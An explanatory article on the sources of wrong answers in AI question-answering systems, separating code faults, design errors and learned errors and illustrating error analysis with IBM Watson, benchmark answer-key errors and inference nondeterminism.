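# Why AI question-answering systems give wrong answers: faults in the code and errors in what was learned

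## How an answering system works and what counts as its error

An AI question-answering system is software that takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general systems, while banks, shops and public offices run narrower ones on their own documents. Most are now built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. These systems give wrong answers for two broad reasons. Sometimes part of the software, or the hardware it runs on, malfunctions. At other times every part does what its programmers wrote it to do, but the answer is still false because of what the model learned or what its makers asked for. The two kinds of error look the same on the screen but need very different repairs, so it helps to know which parts of the system programmers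 wrote and which the model learned in training.

### One question, stage by stage

Suppose a city library runs an assistant on its website, and a reader types "When does the Eastgate branch close on Friday?" The right answer is 8 p.m. The question first reaches the serving code, the software that runs a trained model for users. Programmers wrote all of this code, which picks a machine to handle the request and assembles the model's input text.

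That text opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The library's system prompt might tell the model to answer from the library's own pages and to say when those pages don't contain the answer. A person wrote these instructions and code inserts them, but usually no code enforces them. The network receives them as more text, and how closely its output follows them depends on its weights, the numbers set by training rather than by a programmer.

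In the next step, retrieval, the system searches a collection or the web for documents to put alongside the question. Many systems use a second, smaller network to turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Written code then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and pastes in the top few. This stage therefore depends both on training, which set the measure of similarity, and on people, who chose the collection and the number of passages to keep.

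Code then cuts the whole text into tokens, units that are often pieces of words, and swaps each one for its number in a fixed list. "Eastgate" might become "East" and "gate". The list is an odd hybrid. An algorithm usually builds it before training by counting which sequences of characters turn up most often in a sample of text, so nobody writes the entries by hand and yet they are not weights either. (The cutting causes some errors of its own, such as miscounted letters.)

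The network turns each token number into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using its own weights. Most layers also mix information between positions, so the numbers at "Friday" come to depend on "Eastgate" and on the opening hours earlier in the text. A bare version of the code, perhaps a few hundred lines long, fixes the order of these operations. A large model has billions of weights, which determine what it outputs.

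What comes out is one score for every token in the list. Written code converts the scores z into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The temperature, T, is a setting that someone chooses. Suppose the answer so far is "The Eastgate branch closes at", and the only candidates that matter for the next token are "8", "5" and "6", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 0.5 they are about 98%, 2% and well under 1%. In the next step, called sampling, code draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then runs the network again for the following token, and repeats this until a stop token comes up or the answer reaches a length limit. At T = 1 about one reader in nine would be told 5 p.m., even with no fault in the code. The same loop produces the long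 working that many current models write before an answer, and the commands they use to call a calculator or a search engine.

Last, an output filter may check the text. Some filters are handwritten lists of forbidden patterns. Others are networks that score the text for content such as medical advice. If the score exceeds a threshold written in the code, the code replaces the answer with a refusal.

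### Where the weights come from

Pretraining starts from random weights. The training code feeds the network a stretch of existing text and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 84% gives a penalty of 0.17, and 11% gives 2.2. The code uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. The penalty measures how well the network predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true. This is one cause of hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

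After the initial training, developers usually continue the same procedure on sample conversations that contain the kind of answer they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human raters, from another network trained on raters' preferences, or from a program that can check the answer, as in arithmetic. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the public uses the system.

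People therefore write the network's layout, the penalty, the update rule and the reward, and they pick the training text. Nobody writes a line of code that favours "5" on Fridays. If the network has that tendency, it is somewhere in the weights and is emergent, which here means only that it arose from training without anyone writing it. Some researchers reserve "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.

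### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Turing (1950) responded to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of error. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An abstract machine, which is a mathematical object, cannot have them by definition. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" commits them even if its circuits are flawless. A language model is fairly close to another of Turing's examples, a machine that uses induction to draw general conclusions from observed cases. Turing wrote of this approach: "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results."

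However, this scheme has no clear place for a programmer's typing mistake on hardware that works. Philosophers of computing have argued over such errors under the name of miscomputation. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes four kinds, which Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero proposed in 2013. Mistakes are conceptual, as when a designer misreads what the client wanted. Failures are material, and occur when somebody words the requirements wrongly or turns them into a poor algorithm. Slips are errors in the syntax or meaning of the code, most of which programming tools now catch. Operational malfunctions are hardware breakdowns while the program runs.

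*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) argues that a copy of a program cannot go bad in the way a screwdriver can. In the paper's terms, an artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one may expect of its type. If somebody types x + y in a program that should compute x × y, every copy adds equally well, so no copy dysfunctions and the fault is in the design. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) applies the same argument to hardware, using a logic gate that is meant to compute AND but drifts in its sensitivity to voltage and now computes OR. Dewhurst grants that the gate has malfunctioned, but argues that it has not miscomputed, because it still responds as its physical structure dictates. On this view there are, strictly speaking, only hardware problems and programming errors.

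Dewhurst does not want to ban the word "miscomputation", but the argument is a useful reminder that a machine is wrong only relative to some standard outside its present behaviour, and that there are several to choose from. Primiero distinguishes three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. A system is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires, procedurally correct if it does what its algorithm sets out, and executionally correct if it runs the program properly on its machine.

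All three work for serving code, but the first doesn't work for the weights. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, since its function emerges from the training data. No document states what the network should output for the Eastgate question, so the answer, 5, can only be checked against the branch's actual closing time, which is 8. Buda and colleagues call such a mismatch a prediction error and regard some of it as inevitable, because training on examples only approximates the target function and the data contain noise that no model can predict. They also describe Turing's errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design, which is narrower than what he wrote, since his inductive machine can go wrong without being badly designed. They add errors of justification, where the answer is right for a bad reason, as when an image classifier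 told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

### Three kinds of error and the test between them

A *code fault*, or algorithmic fault, occurs when part of the written software, or the hardware it runs on, does not do what its specification requires. The wrong plus sign in the x + y program is an example. Floridi and colleagues would call it a design error, but someone looking for a cause needs a narrower term, because a wrong plus sign and an unwise setting are in different places and different people often have to fix them. A *design error* in the narrower sense is a choice, such as a setting, instruction or reward, that the system carries out exactly as written and that itself causes wrong answers. A *learned error*, or emergent output failure, is a wrong answer that the trained weights produce while the code runs as specified.

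The first step of the test is to determine whether a perfect execution of the same design would give the same wrong answer. If not, the error is a code fault. If so, the second step is to determine whether the cause lies in a choice that someone wrote down or in the weights.

Here are three ways for the library's assistant to answer "5 p.m."

- The retrieval code should paste in the best-ranked page. A counting mistake makes it paste the second-best, an old notice of Eastgate's summer hours, and the network copies the hour from it accurately. A perfect execution would have supplied the right page and, with it, 8 p.m. This is a code fault, even though the wrong words came out of the network.
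- Last spring a librarian set the system to refresh its copies of the web pages once a year. Eastgate began to stay open until 8 in September. The code keeps to the schedule, finds the right page in its outdated version, and would do so on a flawless machine too. The cause is a line in a settings file, which makes it a design error.
- The current page is in the text and the instructions are sensible. The network still gives "5" the highest score, perhaps because so many of the libraries in its training text close at five on Fridays. A flawless machine would compute the same scores, and no setting or instruction mentions five. This one is a learned error.

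Sampling complicates the first step, since even a perfect execution may not repeat a particular answer. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates errors, treats a computation as a relation, in which one input may have several outputs. For sampled answers, the comparison is therefore between rates. If a flawless system would give 5 p.m. about as often as the live one does, the code is probably not the cause. The survey also covers masked faults, which occur but leave an output that still meets the specification. Because of these faults, a right answer is weak evidence that the code is sound. If the summer notice had also given 8 p.m., nobody would have noticed the counting mistake.

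### Whether the line is stable

Some errors come from both the weights and the settings. The weights make "5" a candidate, and setting the temperature to T = 1 gives it an 11% chance of being chosen, instead of roughly 2% at a lower temperature. More generally, training is itself an algorithm, which people wrote and ran on data that people chose, so it is unclear why the search for a cause should stop at the weights.

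*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) presents the dispute as a classroom dialogue about a real incident. In January 2016, Google Translate began to translate "Russia" as "Mordor" when converting Ukrainian text into Russian, mirroring the language some Ukrainians used after the annexation of Crimea. One pupil objects that this is no real error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another doubts that anybody's specification was to run a neural network over text from the Ukrainian internet. A third suggests that the program contains no mistake if the training data are merely an input, but does if Google had to modify its algorithm. A fourth finds it quite strange that the kind of error would then depend on what Google did about it. Buda and colleagues would avoid this problem, because they count any error in the training data or the training procedure as a design error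 of the whole system. On that view, many learned errors are also design errors.

Predictable failures make the objection harder to dismiss. If developers know that their model will get some share of closing times wrong and release it anyway, the wrong answers start to look like a property of the product. Floridi and colleagues count a harmful side effect as a malfunction only if it is avoidable, meaning that something comparable does the same job without it. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor malfunctions, but a petrol car that pollutes did not until cleaner cars of similar cost and usefulness became common. If this criterion is extended to false answers, the same error rate could be a limitation of the technology one year and a defect the next, without any change to the model's weights.

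*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that many experts would call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning as readily as bugs, and that treating individual errors as inevitable displaces responsibility for the harm they cause. Calling an error "learned" could easily become an excuse of this kind. Faults in ordinary code are not perfectly clear-cut either. The claim that all software failures are design errors assumes that software is self-contained and fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on. *Can’t software malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) argues that neither assumption holds in modern systems, and that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed and why.

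Most of this seems right, but it is compatible with keeping the three kinds of error, which are places in a chain of causes. One wrong answer may have causes at two of them. The distinction is useful in practice because each kind is tested for and repaired differently. To check for a code fault, an engineer runs the same input and weights through a trusted copy of the software, or on another machine, and sees whether the answer changes. Correcting the line of code or replacing the chip removes that cause. To check for a design error, the engineer leaves the code and weights alone and changes the suspected setting or sentence. A learned error still appears in both tests. Repairing it takes further training, which will more often lower the rate of wrong answers than bring it to zero, or something outside the network, such as code that copies closing times straight from the page. The Stanford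 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel for conventional programs, where a detailed account of the hardware is a redundant explanation of a syntax error because it is enough to show that the code departs from its specification.

Errors caused by rewards are the hardest to classify, because people write the rewards but they affect answers only through the weights. Suppose training rewarded a confident answer over "I don't know", and a library's assistant now gives a closing time for a branch whose page does not list one. For the library this is a learned error, because the cause is not in anything it can edit. It is also a design error for the developer, who can change the reward and retrain the model. Neither label determines who is responsible, since the developer chose the reward and the library chose to offer the assistant to its readers.

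## Sorting wrong answers into classes

A single wrong answer gives little idea of what to fix. The library's assistant might misstate a closing time once a year or every Friday, and checking the code, settings and weights for every complaint takes too long. Developers therefore tend to collect many failures first, sort them into classes, and investigate the classes that do the most harm. This is usually called error analysis.

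### The procedure

The work starts with a test set, which is a collection of questions with an answer key. The questions should resemble those that users ask. They must also stay the same from one version of the system to the next, or a better score might only mean that the questions were easier. Ideally, the developers never read the test set, which is then called blind. A developer who has read a test question will be tempted to write a repair for that one question, which raises the score without improving the system's answers to other questions. Developers read failures from a separate development set instead.

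Suppose the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 development questions correctly. A librarian reads the 200 failures and puts 90 of them under holiday hours, 60 under reservations, and 50 under a mixture of things with little in common. If somebody fixed every holiday-hours error, accuracy would rise from 80% to 89%. That gain of 9 points is the *headroom* of the class, the most that a perfect repair could add:

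headroom = (the class's share of all questions) × (the share of those that the system gets wrong)

If 150 of the 1,000 questions concern holiday hours, this is 15% × 60% = 9%.

Because headroom is an upper limit, the largest class isn't always the one to work on first. A repair that will probably fix a third of the holiday errors is worth 3 points, while an afternoon's work might fix nearly all 60 reservation errors and be worth almost 6. The count also doesn't measure harm. A wrong closing time may cost somebody a bus fare, but a wrong answer about a medicine could do far more harm, so a small class should sometimes come first.

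### How IBM sorted Watson's failures

An unusually full public record of this procedure comes from Watson, the system IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The host reads out a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it.

Watson predates large language models and had a very different design. Its code analysed the clue, searched a stored collection of texts and drew up a list of candidate answers. Fifty components called evidence scorers then rated the candidates, for instance on whether each was the right type of thing. A final component, with weights learned from past clues, merged the ratings into one confidence figure per candidate and ranked the list.

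*Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how about two dozen researchers developed Watson, which grew to more than 500,000 lines of code. They ran the current version, looked for classes of failure, and estimated how much fixing each class could improve the system. If the possible gain was large enough, a small group proposed a repair, built it, and tested it both alone and inside the whole system. When several repairs were ready, the team combined them into a new release, ran the full set of tests, and started again. They hoped this routine would prevent narrow repairs, which they called "mole whacking".

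A test on 3,500 questions produced nearly 90 gigabytes of output, far more than anyone could read. The team therefore wrote the Watson Error Analysis Tool, which stored every experiment and let researchers filter the failures. One filter selected recall failures, in which the right answer was not on the list of candidates. Another selected ranking failures, in which the right answer was on the list but a different candidate came first. After a recall failure, developers need to improve the search or the generation of candidates, since better scoring cannot help if the right answer is not on the list. After a ranking failure, they should examine the evidence scorers or the merging component.

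A trial of PIQUANT, an older IBM system, shows why it is useful to find out where a system loses answers. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that PIQUANT answered 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. For more than 90% of the clues, its collection of texts contained the answer, though not always the evidence to justify it. Answers missing from the collection can therefore account for fewer than 10 of the 87 percentage points that PIQUANT lost. It lost the rest because it failed to find the answer or to recognise it.

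The analysis tool could also compare two versions of Watson on a single clue. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the right answer was "Sam", which one version ranked 32nd and the other ranked first. The tool highlighted the scores that differed between the versions, so a developer could start with those instead of reading several hundred columns of figures.

The team sometimes dropped an investigation because of the headroom estimate. One clue concerned the crusading knight in *Ivanhoe*, whose father disinherits him "because of his love for her". The answer is Rowena. A human reader sees that "her" refers to the answer, but a purely grammatical analysis could just as easily choose "his" and look for a man. The team suspected that clues mixing male and female pronouns were a frequent source of error, but a check showed that such clues are extremely rare. The difficulty was also peculiar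 to *Jeopardy!*, which phrases its questions as statements. An ordinary question would use "whom" instead of "her", which would remove the ambiguity. The team understood the cause of the failure but left it unfixed, because a repair would have changed almost no other answers.

### What removing a component can show

The class of a wrong answer suggests which part of the system may be at fault. Developers often measure what a part contributes by removing it and running the same test again, which is called ablation. Removing all 50 of Watson's evidence scorers lowered its accuracy from 71.1% to 50.0% on 3,508 clues that the researchers had never seen. However, when Brown and colleagues removed only one scorer at a time, the loss never reached 1 percentage point and was rarely distinguishable from chance.

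Small individual effects are partly to be expected, since 21.1 points divided among 50 scorers is about 0.4 each. But the figures for answer typing suggest that the scorers also overlapped. Sixteen of the 50 checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city or a person, and removing all 16 lowered Watson's score by nearly 5 points. Adding back only the best of them raised it by 3 points. Yet removing that scorer from the complete system must have lowered the score by less than 1 point, as removing any single scorer did, so the remaining scorers evidently made up for most of its absence. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge that doesn't depend on any single cable.

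Overlap of this kind makes it hard to tell whether a particular component is at fault. A useful scorer can look worthless in an ablation because the other scorers compensate for its removal. When a developer traces a single wrong answer, one scorer can instead look more important than it is. Suppose that four scorers each slightly favour the wrong candidate, and that correcting any one of them would put the right candidate on top. A developer who corrects the second scorer will see the answer change and may conclude that it was the sole cause, even though correcting any of the other three would have had the same effect.

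The team worked around the problem in several ways. They removed related components as a group, as with answer typing. They also added components one at a time to a much simpler Watson with only one evidence scorer, and many of them raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points. They tested components that rarely applied on only the questions they were meant for. One that used geographical knowledge raised accuracy on such questions by 1.9 points. If one clue in ten were of that kind (an invented share), the gain over all clues would be 0.19 points, too small to detect with the team's usual test sets. Watson would not run without its merging component, so they replaced it with a very simple one, and accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

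### Telling a difference from luck

In the team's experience, a test set of a few thousand questions was usually enough to distinguish two versions whose accuracy differed by at least half a percentage point. The margin of error on a single accuracy figure is larger, about 1.5 points in either direction for 3,500 questions and an accuracy near 71%. The team could detect smaller differences because both versions answered the same questions, which allowed it to use McNemar's test. This test counts only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong.

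Here is an invented example with 3,500 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 2,450 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 48 | 972 |

The old version got 2,480 questions right (70.9%) and the new one 2,498 (71.4%). The outcome changed on 78 questions, with 48 gains and 30 losses. If the new version were really no better or worse, each of these 78 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

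(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (48 − 30)² / 78 = 4.15

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the improvement barely passes the usual threshold. An exact calculation based on coin tosses puts the probability slightly above 5%, so a careful developer would want to test more questions. The evidence would look much weaker if the two results were treated as separate samples, because chance would then produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time.

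A repair that changes the outcome on many questions needs a larger net gain to be convincing. If the new version had fixed 218 answers and broken 200 others, its accuracy would have risen by the same half point, but the statistic would be 18² / 418, or 0.78, which is no evidence of improvement.

### The Toronto answer

Watson's best-known mistake came in February 2011, in a televised match against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The last round of a game, Final Jeopardy, has a single clue that all the players answer in writing. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Both men correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

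David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained the mistake on an IBM blog without attributing it to a code fault. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports his explanation that *Jeopardy!* category names only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson tended to give them little weight, and that the words "U.S. city" did not appear in the clue. He also pointed out that several American towns are named Toronto and that the Canadian city has an American League baseball team. *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match* (Heussner, 2011) adds that Watson learned in training to give categories little weight, and that the mistake puzzled even IBM's own developers. Ferrucci was franker in an interview for *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011): "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there."

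IBM's company history page, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, confirms the answer and explains that the five question marks showed low confidence, but gives no cause for the error. The explanation therefore rests on Ferrucci's remarks at the time, which list plausible influences. Nobody has published an experiment that removed one of them to see whether the answer changed.

Watson's error was a ranking failure, because Chicago, the right answer, was second on its list. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a similar error from the same broadcast, on a clue that called for an art period, not an artist. The right answer was again among Watson's candidates, but with a low probability. Both errors were failures of answer typing, which was the job of those 16 scorers.

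Sources disagree about how confident Watson was in "Toronto". Rashid and Heussner both report about 30%. The journalist Stephen Baker, in a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2019), gives 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Both figures for Toronto are low for this game. On an ordinary clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering breaks even at 50% confidence if one ignores the opponents. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) takes the opponents into account and puts the break-even point at about 43% for an average human contestant when plenty of the game remains. Baker writes that Watson would not have buzzed on such a clue. In Final Jeopardy, though, every player has to answer. The team had considered programming Watson to say it didn't know, but decided to let it guess.

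Watson had bet only $947, which limited its loss but is not evidence of how confident it was in Toronto. Players in Final Jeopardy write down their bets before they see the clue, as Tesauro and colleagues explain, so Rashid is wrong to present the small bet as a clever response to low confidence in the answer.

A later account suggests that the error resulted more from a deliberate choice. In The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* (2019), Mike Moran, who used to work with the IBM researchers, recalls them telling him that Watson had at first used the category to exclude candidates, which would have eliminated Toronto. The team switched this filter off because so many category names are jokes and puns that Watson got more answers right without it. Moran thinks they overlooked that the final category is never a joke. His account is second-hand,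 and he swaps the hero and the battle when he retells the clue, but it fits with what Ferrucci said. If his account is accurate, the mistake was partly a design error, because people removed the filter, and partly a learned one, because training then set the small weight that the category still had.

A code fault still can't be ruled out. Rashid also quotes a television producer who said that Watson had crashed several times during the taping. No one has connected the crashes with the Toronto answer. Running the clue again on a machine that was working properly would have been the way to check, but none of these accounts mentions such a test.

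### Sorting the errors of a language model

Much of this detail is missing when the system is a language model. Watson's developers had a list of candidate answers, with hundreds of separate scores for each. A language model produces scores for the next token, and none of them represents the quality of the evidence or the type of the answer. Developers can still record what the written code passes along, such as retrieved documents added to the text. But the network has no component labelled for a task such as checking that the answer is a city.

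Repeated sampling is a rough substitute for the list of candidates. Suppose a developer asks the library's assistant the Eastgate question 100 times. If it answers "5 p.m." 80 times and "8 p.m." 15 times, the error resembles a ranking failure. If "8 p.m." never appears, the error looks more like a recall failure. However, an answer with a 3% chance of appearing each time will be missing from 100 samples about 5% of the time, and the model might readily give the missing answer if someone reworded the question.

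Sorting usually begins with the answers themselves. Many tests of short factual questions grade each response as correct, wrong or abstained. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". The distinction between wrong answers and abstentions is older than language models. Ferrucci and colleagues measured Watson by the percentage of questions it chose to answer and by its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. They used "accuracy" only for the precision of a system that answers every question.

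A single score can hide the difference between wrong answers and abstentions. Here are two invented assistants, each tested on 1,000 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| **Assistant B** | 620 | 80 | 300 | 89% |

Counting only correct answers puts A ahead, although A misinforms almost four times as many people, and it also rewards guessing. How useful B's caution is depends on which questions it skips. Ferrucci and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered them all. If a system's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, 80% of its answers will be right. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its accuracy stays at 40% however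 many questions it skips.

Abstentions also need sorting. "I don't know" is the best answer when the library's page doesn't list a closing time, but it is a failure when the time is in the first line of the page. A good test set should include both kinds of question, and its answer key should mark abstention as correct when the page doesn't contain the answer.

For wrong answers, a common scheme separates errors of factuality, where the answer conflicts with the world, from errors of faithfulness, where it conflicts with the text the model received. One answer can fail on either count or on both. For a system with retrieval, comparing the answer with the recorded documents and with the truth gives classes like these:

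| Class | Library example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a document that is false or out of date | Repeats the summer hours from an old notice | The collection and the retrieval code |
| Conflicts with a document that is right | The page has 8 p.m., the answer is 5 p.m. | The full input text, then the model |
| Has no document behind it | No page lists the hours, but the assistant gives some | Retrieval, then the rewards and instructions on abstention |
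| True, but answers another question | Gives Saturday's hours | The wording of the question and the conversation so far |

These classes describe symptoms, and a symptom can have more than one cause. An answer that repeats an outdated notice, for example, may come from a code fault or a design error. The wrong answers in the second row could come from the weights or from a faulty chip. The table only helps to decide what to check first. Having two people sort the same hundred failures separately is also worthwhile. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague for the counts to mean much.

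### When the grader or the answer key is wrong

This sorting assumes that the answers marked wrong are wrong, and even human judges can disagree about that. MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* describes a clue about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast. Jennings answered that Eyser was missing a hand, and Watson answered "leg". The right answer was that he was missing a leg. The host accepted Watson's answer at first, because a human player who said "leg" might have been correcting Jennings. But Watson could not recognise the other contestants' answers, so the show counted its answer as wrong.

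Developers with thousands of answers to grade usually use a program. The simplest kind compares each answer with the key character by character, so it would reject "20:00" or "eight in the evening" if the key has "8 p.m." Many developers now give the question, the key and the answer to a second language model to grade. This handles different wordings much better, but the grading model may accept a long answer that mentions the right time along with two wrong ones, or classify a cautious answer as an abstention.

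Small error rates in the grader can matter a great deal when the system under test is good. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, it rejects about 14 right answers and 270 wrong ones, so about 5% of the rejected answers are actually right. If 970 are right, it rejects about 19 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so the share rises to roughly two in five. A developer who sorts these rejected answers into classes will attribute many of the grader's mistakes to the system. Checking a sample of the rejected answers by hand takes little effort and helps guard against this. The developer also needs to check a sample of the accepted answers to find wrong ones that the grader missed.

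The same thing happens if the answer key is wrong, and a grader that relies on the key cannot correct it. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) presented a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338 problems.

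A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, a less authoritative source, lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350, which does add up to 42%. The changes affected the wording of problems as well as the evaluation procedures, so 42% can't be taken as the share of false answers in the key. A badly worded problem can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, if the model solves the problem as written and the key holds the solution to the one its author had in mind.

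According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. Scores may have risen because the old version marked some right answers wrong, although removing broken problems would also raise them. The similar ranking suggests that the faults had lowered the models' scores by roughly similar amounts, so they probably did only modest harm to comparisons between models. They were much more misleading for anyone who treated a model's failures as a sample of what it could not do, because an unknown share of those failures came from errors in the benchmark.

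An audit can introduce bias if it covers only the questions marked wrong. Corrections can then only raise the score, and wrong answers that match errors in the answer key stay hidden. Reviewing the whole set, or a random sample of it, is fairer.

Some newer tests don't need an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. The best-known result so far is 3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A false proof should not pass, but the check covers only the proof, so a person still has to make sure that the Lean statement matches the conjecture mathematicians meant.

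## Checking the code and hardware that run the model

Suppose the library's assistant has wrongly told a reader that Eastgate closes at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the log records that the right page was in the model's input. It makes sense to check the serving code and hardware first, because an engineer can test them without a theory of what the model learned. A fault there would also make later checks unreliable, since rewording an instruction proves little if the machine garbles the text it receives.

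### The order of checks

The engineer first saves the exact text the network received, along with the settings, the version of the weights, the time and the machine that answered. The engineer then runs four checks, roughly in order of increasing effort.

1. Repeat the question many times on the live system and count the answers. Ten repeats are too few, since an answer with an 11% chance will be absent from all of them about 31% of the time. The engineer also notes whether the wrong answers cluster on one machine or at one time of day.
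2. Run the same input and weights through a reference implementation, a plain and slow version of the software. If "5 p.m." comes up much less often there, the fast version is under suspicion.
3. Run them on another kind of chip, or at least on another machine of the same kind.
4. Undo recent changes one by one. If 64 changes went live since the last good day, the engineer can restore the version at the midpoint, see whether the error persists, and repeat with the half that remains. Six tests are enough, provided that a single change is responsible and every test gives a reliable verdict.

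Developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, already work much like this. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved bugs in these programs that made answers worse without producing an error message. The most common steps were switching settings on and off and reducing the failure to a small test, each used in more than 60% of cases. In about half, developers compared the results with those of another program.

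### Why the same input can give different answers

At a temperature of 0, the code skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, getting a different answer to the same question is usually not proof of a fault.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The answers then differed more as they continued, because each token becomes part of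 the input for the next.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most values in a network with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different results when it adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

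The order of additions can change between two identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the parallel threads on a graphics chip (GPU), whose timing can affect that order. Thinking Machines quotes a passage that also appears in the paper and argues that it misses the main cause. Its researchers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time, even though the chip was working in parallel. They argue that when a language model runs normally, no operation depends on which thread finishes first.

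The main cause in their account is the changing size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together for speed. When the batch is small, the code may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, then add up the partial sums. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. The order of additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which the person asking can't see or control. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, gives the same explanation in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and has added a mode to SGLang that removes the effect.

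These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated both variations on that contest. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

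This kind of variation isn't a code fault under the definition used here, because nothing in the specification requires identical rounding. It results from a choice to favour speed. Thinking Machines wrote routines that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 Feynman answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the routines increased the time from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) warns that a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Repeatability does give engineers a cleaner test, because if the answer changes after an update, ordinary variation can't be the explanation.

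### Finding where the fast version departs from the reference

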